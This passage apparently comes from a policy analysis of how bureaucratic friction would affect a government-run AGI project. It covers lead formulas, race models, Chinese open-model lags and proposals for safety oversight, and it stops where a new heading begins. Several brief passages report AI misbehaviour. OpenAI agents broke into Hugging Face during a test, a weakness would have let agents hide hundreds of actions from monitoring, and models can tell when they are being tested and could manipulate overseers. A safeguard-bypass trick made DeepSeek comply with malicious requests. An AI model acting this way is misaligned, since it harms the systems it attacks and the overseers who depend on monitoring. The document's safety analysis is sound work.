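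Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges this but largely accepts the result. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

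If every company doubled its speed, 24 months of work would take 12, and the new agency would be nine months late instead of 12. But the companies would make as much progress in those nine months as they used to make in 18, so the project would fall further behind in ability despite the shorter delay.

The formula still works when progress accelerates, as long as r compares the project with a company at the same level of ability. The value of r would fall if the project were slow to use its own models. A project that had to wait two months for approval to use each new model would miss some of the acceleration that METR describes.

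### Pooling the companies' computers

The main argument that a government project could be faster is that it could pool computing power. The leading companies divide the available chips among themselves and probably repeat many of each other's experiments. A single project could use all those chips for its best model and run each experiment once.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that merging the companies' computers would give the project four to five times as much computing power as the largest existing effort. That alone would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. With spending at the level of the Apollo moon program, about $244 billion a year in today's economy, it would come forward by about two years. By the end of 2027, the project could do a training run 10,000 times as large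 as GPT-4's.

Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, so their estimate leaves out most of the obstacles a project would face. They also warned that some steps have to happen in sequence, since engineers need to run smaller tests before they risk a huge training run. The $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026 is about three times the budget in the Apollo comparison, although some of it pays for other things. The argument that a government project would be fast therefore depends more on pooling computers than on federal money.

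Newer figures support a gain of about a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as many. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. At that rate, it would have reached the combined total by itself in about 11 months. Both this estimate and Berg and Ho's come from Epoch AI, so they aren't independent.

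A government could use more of the same chips for research. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its customers. If the project shut down the companies' products and used every chip for research, it would have about seven times OpenAI's research computing power, equal to roughly 17 months of growth. It would also lose the products' revenue and cut off around a billion users.

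A government project could also take some chips from outside the AI companies, which would leave less computing power for the owners' other customers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

The gain could be smaller if Google's chips didn't work well with Nvidia's in one training run. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the H100 figures compare the chips' peak speeds. They don't measure how well the chips would work together, and engineers might have to rewrite a lot of software first. The gain would also shrink if the industry became more concentrated. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the two or three largest AI companies would hold 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, up from 5–10%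 in 2025. If only two equally large companies were left to merge, the merger would double the computing power each had alone, which is worth six months of growth at OpenAI's recent rate.

### A head start or a faster pace

A merger can combine the companies' computers only once. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a model that shows why this matters. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also takes compute. If time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, as they did from 2019 to 2025, then:

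growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Here c is a constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked the theoretical model by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory requires, although they call this evidence limited.

The growth rate drives progress in this model, so pooling would give the project a jump in ability and then leave it growing at the old rate. It is more accurate to treat the gain as a head start of h months than as a permanently higher r:

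D = S + (W − h)/r − W

Suppose a merger starts six months late and friction slows it to 0.8 of the companies' pace. If pooling gives it the full 11-month head start, it has 13 months of work left at the companies' pace and finishes nearly two months before they would have. With half that head start, it finishes about five months after they would have. It breaks even at 9.6 months. The earlier merger case, with an r of 1.1, finishes at the same time as this one would with a head start of about six and a half months.

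The project would also have to keep adding computers as fast as investors would have. Suppose Congress let the project's computing power double each year instead of quadrupling. The growth rate in the formula would halve, and r would fall to 0.5 even with no other friction. If the merger took six months to start, it would be eight months late despite its 11-month head start. Private growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that it will because larger computing projects take longer to complete.

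Whitfill and colleagues' model favors pooling because it assumes that only computing power limits progress in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible bottlenecks, including data and human researchers. Extra chips would do little for a project short of either. METR's work at Anthropic also fits the model poorly. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but in the model any lasting change of pace comes from computing power. More computing power for experiments could still have contributed to the acceleration.

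It is unclear whether extra computers can make up for missing researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In its basic model, computers and research labor are good substitutes. When it accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding more of one helps little without adding more of the other. A merger that kept the companies' staff would gain from pooling in either case, but one that lost 40% of its researchers to citizenship rules might have far more chips than it could use well.

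Forethought can't tell whether the gain from pooling would outweigh the added bureaucracy and reduced innovation. It also suggests that a single American project might provoke China into trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Berg and Ho also mention that a conflict over Taiwan could threaten the chip supply.

The loss of competition could slow the project more than an outside observer would notice. When five companies race, the best-managed one sets the pace, and that can be a different company each year. A merged project has one management, which has to make thousands of decisions about what to test, whom to promote and which bugs to fix first. If that management is only average, the project will be slower than the leading company was, and the extra computers will have to make up the difference before they produce any gain.

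### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for the start-up delay, where there are GAO figures on contract times and published Pentagon clearance times, although a project with the president's support would probably move faster. The 19-month wait for funding assumes that the decision comes just after the deadline for a budget request, so it could be shorter too.

Nobody has measured r for AI research under government control, so 0.8 and 0.95 are guesses. An r of about 0.8 would result if network checkpoints took up a tenth of researchers' time and waiting for approvals took up a tenth of what remained, but those fractions are also guesses. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.7, with the other inputs unchanged, would increase the new agency's delay from about nine months to 16.

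The estimate of the number of chips used for pooling is reasonable but has a wide margin of error. Google DeepMind's share alone could be from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Converting chips into months of research progress depends on a disputed model. W is a forecast of when private companies would reach AGI, and forecasters disagree by decades.

r would be the easiest of these inputs to improve. A company could give the same research tasks to two similar teams, one on its normal systems and one on an isolated network with government-style approvals, and compare how long they took. A trial lasting a few months would replace the guess about daily friction with a measurement, though it would miss the effects of resignations and bad management.

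## Working out who gains the lead

A developer's lead is how many months ahead it is of the next developer. Who gains from bureaucracy depends on which rivals are still working, how far behind they start and how much they learn from the leader.

### How far behind the rivals are

If the government took over only one company, its nearest rivals would be other American companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on one index of model ability, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). All four companies were ahead of Kimi K3 within about two months of its release, so the gaps between them are probably a few months at most.

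If the government took over all the leading American companies, the next most advanced developer would be Chinese. Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can download and run them, also come from China. People who use an open model can't get ahead of the company that published it, but they reach its level without paying to train it. An estimate of how far open models lag therefore also roughly applies to Chinese developers and to everyone who builds on their work.

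Three organizations have published most of the recent measurements. Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Tester and date | Models tested | Ability | Lag behind leading closed models |
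|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models | Overall | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall; cyberattacks | 6 months; 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
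| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may get stuck either because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The gap has narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

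The estimates in the table differ in large part because they use different tests. Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks, and the forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Doubling Epoch AI's four months would bring it close to CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. The post also warns that private testers may use outside companies to run the open models, and that a poorly run copy would make the gap look too large.

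Some analysts think the gap has almost closed. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports. But a percentage gap on one benchmark can't be converted into a lead in months, and when both models score above 80, the better one has little room to extend its lead. Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth suggests American companies were still moving quickly.

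These estimates are also backward-looking. A four-month lag means that the leaders were at the follower's present level four months ago. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. Suppose a follower is eight points behind on an index and the leaders gained those points in four months. If a chip shortage limits the follower to one point a month, it will take eight months to reach the leaders' present level. An AGI race depends on the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure in advance.

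Given the most recent measurements, about seven months is a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese developers trail the leaders in late 2026. It could be too low, because companies may use their best models internally for months before selling them, and comparisons of released models don't capture this.

### What slows the rivals

Chinese developers are also slowed, mainly by a shortage of computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

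American policy has recently made the shortage worse. Chinese companies had been getting around the ban on importing advanced American chips by renting them in foreign data centers. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for such arrangements above the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, which has been releasing a major model every six months, expects to take 12 months or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship in November but could delay it into 2027. These accounts come from unnamed people close to the companies, who might have reasons to exaggerate the damage. They fit Ahmed's (2026) assessment in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may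 fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

The Chinese state also hinders its own developers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Repeated training failures delayed the model and led DeepSeek to return to Nvidia chips. Beijing accepted a delay to reduce the country's dependence on American suppliers, a goal unrelated to the model's quality. An American project might make a similar trade-off, for example by buying only from domestic factories.

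Each month of delay for a rival adds a month to the leader's lead. If the chip rule set Chinese developers back by six months, it would offset half of the 12 months that a new American agency might lose. But the government could impose that rule without running an AGI project. Forethought suggests that centralizing American AGI work could also shrink the lead, because China might respond by centralizing too and might be better at it.

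### The lead formula

Let L be the lead in months before any bureaucratic friction, and D the project's delay. Spillover is the part of the leader's delay that also delays its followers, because they learn or copy from it. If s is that share, then:

New lead = L − (1 − s)D

AGI arrives later by the smaller of D and L + sD

Without friction, the rival would have finished L months after the leader. Friction makes the leader D months late and the rival sD months late, so the gap between them shrinks by the difference. The world gets AGI from whichever finishes first. For the earlier example of a six-month lead and a 12-month delay, the results are:

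| Spillover share | New lead in months | Delay to the world's first AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 (the rival is ahead) | 6 months |
| 0.25 | −3 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 0 (a tie) | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 | 12 months |

The project keeps some of its lead only if s is greater than 1 − L/D, which is one half in this example.

The same formula applies to the earlier estimates of the project's delay, which were 12 months for a new agency and 3.3 months for companies that the government keeps intact under contract. The two-month gap to a free American company is an assumption.

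| Next developer | New agency, s = 0 | New agency, s = 0.5 | Companies under contract, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company, 2 months behind | −10 | −4 | −1.3 |
| Chinese developer, 7 months behind | −5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Chinese developer, 9 months behind | −3 | 3 | 5.7 |

A project that left other American companies free would lose the lead to one of them in every case shown, even with the mildest friction. With no spillover, the world would then get AGI only two months later than otherwise, however slow the project was. A project that included all the leading companies and left their teams alone could stay ahead of China. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, a new agency would need spillover of more than about 40% to stay ahead of them.

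### How much of the delay would reach rivals

Nobody has measured s, so it has to be judged from how rivals learn.

Followers learn partly from published research, from staff who change jobs, and from seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several companies followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. In both cases the followers would have started later if the leader had finished later. But leaders also get ideas from followers, so bureaucracy that slowed the leader wouldn't delay all of the followers' work.

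Followers also train their models on answers from the leaders' models, which is usually called distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the results to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes this case, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that showed the practice had spread from universities to industry. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation.

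Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Smaller copies perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek's R1 scored 72%, a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. A distilled model may also do well on the benchmarks its makers had in mind but worse on other tasks.

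Experts disagree about how much distillation helped Kimi K3. Moonshot credits its own changes to the model's design, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* concludes that distillation contributed little at most. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws. Both views could be partly right, since a company can be good at training large models and still save time through distillation.

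The best evidence about s is what happened when American companies made copying harder. The Business Times' sources say that better safeguards against distillation have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, so the followers depend on the leaders to some extent. But Moonshot responded by switching to models from Google and Meta. If the government slowed one American company, its followers could learn from another, and s would be close to zero. If it slowed all of them, the followers would have no comparable company to copy, and s would be higher.

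Secrecy would affect both L and s. If the project stopped selling its models and publishing its research, rivals would slow down, which would increase L. But the project's later delays would then barely affect them, so s would fall to almost zero. Suppose s had been 0.5 and the project then ran 12 months late. Had it kept selling and publishing, the delay would also have set the rival back six months. Secrecy would therefore protect the lead only if losing access to the models and research set the rival back more than six months.

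In the extreme case, a rival that relied entirely on stealing finished weights would have to wait as long as the project did, so s would equal 1. Forethought suggests discounting the lead for the risk of theft. With a six-month lead and a one-in-three chance of theft, the expected lead would be about four months. The security controls that slow the project would also reduce that discount.

### What formal models of a race imply

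Losing a lead could also change how carefully everyone behaves. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus its safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

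If there are two teams and each knows where the other stands, the leader can afford this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety level = lead ÷ (enmity × cost of full precautions)

Suppose full precautions take 12 months. A leader six months ahead of a complete enemy can spend those six months on precautions and still win, so its safety level is 0.5. If it spent longer, the rival could overtake it by being less careful. If enmity is only 0.5, the same leader can take full precautions, because the rival could then win only by accepting a 50% chance of disaster, which it likes no better than losing safely.

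An accidental delay uses up the lead without adding any precautions. If friction reduces the lead from six months to three, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. A tie is the worst result, because neither side has time for any precautions. If the rival ends up six months ahead, it can reach the same safety level of 0.5 that the original leader could have reached.

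This result is a problem for anyone who welcomes bureaucracy because it slows AGI. In the first table, a spillover share of 0.5 postponed AGI by the full 12 months but also produced the tie. A share of zero postponed AGI by only six months and left one side with a clear lead.

In the model, there is also a reason to merge the American companies that is unrelated to speed. Armstrong and colleagues found that danger generally rises with the number of teams, and a merger would also widen the gap to the next team. If that gap grew from two months to seven, the leader's safety level against a complete enemy would rise from 0.17 to 0.58. A delay of 3.3 months would then lower it to 0.31. But two American companies may not be complete enemies. At an enmity of 0.25, a two-month lead already allows a safety level of 0.67, so replacing a domestic race with one against China could increase the danger.

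Teams in the model were safest when none of them knew how capable it or its rivals were, because nobody could then calculate exactly how much safety to give up to win. A secret project might lose months without its rivals noticing, so the delay would not immediately change their behavior. But the project's own managers would know, and they are the ones under pressure to make up the time.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats precautions as only slowing a team down, although a company whose AI is unreliable may lose customers or have to repeat work. It also assumes that every team can gain the same amount of safety by giving up the same amount of speed.

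*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that trade safety for speed and focuses more on the state that is behind, which may have the stronger reason to gamble. Suppose a state far behind has a 10% chance of winning if it is careful and a 40% chance if it isn't, but a careless victory brings a 30% chance of disaster. It values a safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe defeat at 0.4. The expected value of being careless is then 0.52, compared with 0.46 for being careful, so the state gambles.

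Now suppose the leader's bureaucracy lets that follower draw level, so that its chances are 50% with care and 80% without. Care is now worth 0.70 to the follower and carelessness 0.64, so it does better by being careful. In this example, an accidental slowdown makes the follower safer, provided the leader doesn't react by cutting its own precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that the leader would cut them. The overall effect depends on which side responds more strongly, and these invented numbers can't settle that.

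### Saving a lead for later

Forethought argues that a country with a larger lead has less reason to race and can afford to slow down later. Speeding up American development could therefore reduce racing by widening the US lead. Forethought thinks a pause would be most useful between human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability, when the systems first become dangerous enough to threaten everyone and safety work is most valuable.

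On this view, start-up delays come at the worst time because they use up the lead while the models are still relatively weak. Suppose a project has a seven-month lead and loses five months to contracts, moves and clearances before it trains anything new. When it later builds a system as capable as its own researchers, it has two months to study that system before a rival catches up. Without the delay, it could have spent all seven months studying it.

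An early lead might also grow. Epoch AI expects leading developers to widen their lead over the next few years by using their own models in research. A project that lost its lead before that happened would also lose the chance to extend it.

The argument depends on the leader pausing when the time comes, which Forethought itself doubts. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead. If it wouldn't pause anyway, an early delay doesn't use up time that the country would have spent on a pause. Some lasting sources of delay, such as slow approval of each new model, would also slow the project during the dangerous period rather than before it, though officials might not use that time for safety.

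### Arguments against racing at all

All this assumes that a lead is worth having. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that both hold back get 3 points each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, they get 2 each. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 0, so both race and end up with less than if both had held back.

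Their main objection is that these numbers leave out the dangers of racing. They list five, including an AI that escapes control, a winner who uses AGI to dominate everyone else, and a preventive war by a country that fears losing. If those dangers reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, each country would rather hold back, as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If they also reduced the value of a two-sided race to below 0, a country would rather lose than race against the other.

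In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to advanced AI are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually believe that advanced AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeds. A technology that powerful would also be very dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and would give whoever ran the project enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the best choice for both sides if each can trust the other to cooperate.

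Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. They think no opponent is certain to, and that deterrence and cooperation can affect whether an opponent races. The behavior of Chinese companies is consistent with this view. These companies are clearly trying to catch up, but Epoch AI notes that some may be aiming for cheap and useful models more than for the most capable ones.

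Bureaucratic delay is a poor substitute for deliberate restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by its goal, so a government that wants to reach AGI first is racing even if bureaucracy slows it down. A national project would alarm China as soon as China heard of it, and the delays would give China time to respond. The government could trade an agreed slowdown for inspections or a matching Chinese limit, but it gets nothing for an unintended one, which China can't rely on to last. The delay's one possible advantage is that a rival who sees the project struggling has less reason to start a war over it.

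### Whether the rivals are less careful

People who fear losing the lead usually assume that the next developer would be less careful. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. Z.ai and DeepSeek had failed in July. No company scored better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

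The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage because they have less of a tradition of publishing safety plans. Chinese companies also have to follow national AI rules that their American rivals don't. Still, two American companies did no better than two Chinese ones, which is a reason not to treat nationality as a measure of care.

Direct tests of the models show a clearer difference. In 2025 CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The results for GLM-5.2 in 2026 were more mixed. It helped with hacking and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered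 its own tests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, as it sometimes did, AISI asked again.

Any weakness in an open model is permanent, because users can remove the safeguards from a copy they run themselves. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models don't cover open ones. If an AGI project fell behind a developer who then published its model, the lead would in effect pass to everyone.

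These tests measure how well a model resists misuse by its users. With AGI, people worry at least as much about whether a developer can control its own system. The leading American developers have had the most conspicuous failures of control, perhaps because their systems are the most capable. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Chinese model with the mixed safety results, to help defend itself.

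The premise therefore holds better for some rivals than for others. If the government took over OpenAI and the slowed project lost its lead to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the evidence gives little reason to expect the new leader to be less careful. If a Chinese developer of open models took the lead instead, its safeguards against misuse would probably be weaker, and nobody could withdraw the model once it was released.

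## Checking whether the delay makes the project safer

If an AGI project finishes a year late, people have an extra year to make it safer. Whether that year helps depends on whether the delay comes while the systems are dangerous, whether people spend it on safety work, and whether bureaucracy slows safety work less than the rest of the research. A delay may meet only some of these conditions. For example, six months of waiting for Congress gives safety researchers time but no new model to study.

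### When the lost months fall

The new agency in the earlier example starts six months late and works at 0.8 of the companies' pace, so it needs 30 months to do 24 months of work. Its 12 months of delay divide like this:

| Stage | Companies | New agency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| First three quarters of the work | 18 months | 22.5 months | 4.5 months |
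| Last quarter of the work | 6 months | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |

Half of the delay occurs before the agency has trained anything, and only an eighth falls in the last quarter, when the systems are most capable and a pause may matter most.

If the companies would take P months to get through the dangerous stage, a project working at a fraction r of their pace would take P/r months, so friction would add P/r − P months. If P is six, the project would have to slow to half the companies' pace to add six months, and to a third to add a year. At a third of their pace, all the work that would take the companies 24 months would take six years, and a rival would almost certainly finish first.

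A project can finish late and still rush the dangerous stage. The merger with an r of 1.1 finishes 3.8 months behind the companies' schedule because of its slow start, but it completes the last quarter in about five and a half months instead of six.

People disagree about when the danger begins. Forethought thinks the crucial time starts at human-level AI, which is roughly where the period covered by the delay formula ends, so the start-up delay adds nothing to it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks some of the danger comes earlier, because a model could escape or manipulate its overseers before its training is complete, and a thief could steal a model that only its developers are using. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports her view, since the agents that did it were well short of AGI. If she is right, delays before human-level AI also have some value, because researchers already have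 real failures to study.

Approvals might also take longer as models become more capable, which would push more of the delay towards the end. Suppose officials take two months to approve each new model for the project's own use, and the project trains two models in the last quarter. That adds four months near the end, when a delay is much more useful. The extra time still helps only if somebody uses it to examine the model, and checking passwords and backups won't reveal whether the model deceives its developers.

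### How much safety work gets done

A slower project gives its safety researchers more months, but they may get less done in each one. If friction slows everyone equally, the two effects cancel out. Safety researchers who work at 0.8 of their normal pace for 30 months do 24 months' worth of work, exactly what they would have done at the companies. With the same number of safety staff, and leaving out the start-up period:

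safety work done before AGI = W × (pace of safety work ÷ pace of the whole project)

Here W is the 24 months the companies would have needed. The table gives the new agency's results in months of work at the companies' pace.

| Pace of safety work | Done during the 30 months of work | Done if safety work also continues during the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18 | 21.6 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 28.8 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 32.4 |
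| 1 | 30 | 36 |

The bottom row describes researchers whom the bureaucracy doesn't affect, such as those at universities, nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute. They would have 36 months before the project reached AGI instead of 24. Much of the case for welcoming a delay depends on these researchers. They get the full benefit only if no rival reaches AGI sooner and they can study capable models, because some failures don't appear in weaker ones. Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, which would let them behave well until the test is over.

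Inside the project, bureaucracy could slow safety work more or less than other work. The UK institute's experience suggests that a government can hire safety researchers more easily than people who make models more capable. But both groups face the same pay limits and clearance rules, and a project short of cleared staff or secure rooms may assign them to model building before safety work.

Bureaucracy would probably hinder outside testers most. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. At a classified project, the same testers might wait eight months for clearances, and the foreigners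 among them might never be admitted.

One answer is to keep as much safety work as possible outside the secret part of the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests this for research on how to verify that other countries are keeping to an agreement on AI. That team could work at a national laboratory with lighter clearances and cooperate with allies, because its tools reveal little about the project's models. But testers looking for deception need access to the model itself, so the project would have to start their clearances early and reserve rooms for them.

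Secrecy also makes it harder to warn the public. A researcher who thinks a company is being reckless can resign and say so, though a contract may limit the details, whereas someone who reveals classified information may go to prison. Forethought adds that a single project would leave fewer people outside it with both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. A merger would remove the reasons competing companies have to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

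Existing law gives whistleblowers on such a project uncertain protection. It covers government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. She would extend protection to anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a disaster less likely.

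### What deliberate brakes look like

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government-run AGI project safer if one is created, without taking a position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Her proposals show how a planned delay differs from an accidental one.

Her project's technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in methods) grew by a set amount. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a thousandfold increase, that would mean about ten, five and four rounds of tests. Tests would therefore come more often when the model improved faster, whereas a budget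 cycle takes the same time whatever the model can do.

Urgent warnings would go directly to the president through a channel like CRITIC, which the government has used for urgent intelligence since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could stop a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would carry out the order. That colleague wouldn't interact with the model while on duty, so the model couldn't manipulate them. The person who stopped the run might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people, up to the project's board. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where any worker on the production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

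For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy a process used by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants. The commission's employees can take a technical objection to a panel of three people, ideally from outside their chain of command. An AGI researcher could do the same, stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and appeal the decision.

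The project would review each large model before its main training began, after it ended, before the project used the model internally, and before anyone gave it new permissions. At each review, the technical team would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe enough, and the board could approve that step only by a supermajority. If each of the four reviews took two weeks, the board would spend eight weeks per model deciding whether it was dangerous. That delay is slightly longer than the one friction adds to the whole last quarter in the example above.

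Under these rules, someone who wanted the project to fail could stop training runs and claim to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage, and mentions a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. She also accepts that by the time the project can train a very advanced model, nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for it. She concludes that the project would then have to stop and wait. Her checkpoints would hold the model back until people understood it better, whereas bureaucratic delay ends when the paperwork is complete, even if they don't.

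She sees an advantage over private companies, since a single project could apply one set of limits without worrying that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. Companies do have that worry. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control, but it rolled the promise back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A single project would also have more researchers free to investigate a warning sign before moving on. However, it could still worry about China overtaking it, and Forethought notes that teams within one project can also race each other.

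The rest of the plan depends on the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give its civilian technical experts the power to block the training or internal use of a model. By contrast, the board that oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants can only make recommendations. Forethought doubts that rules like these would last, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. No design can fully solve that problem, but it would help if the board started work before the project had AI powerful enough to let it ignore the board.

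### The company pauses of 2026

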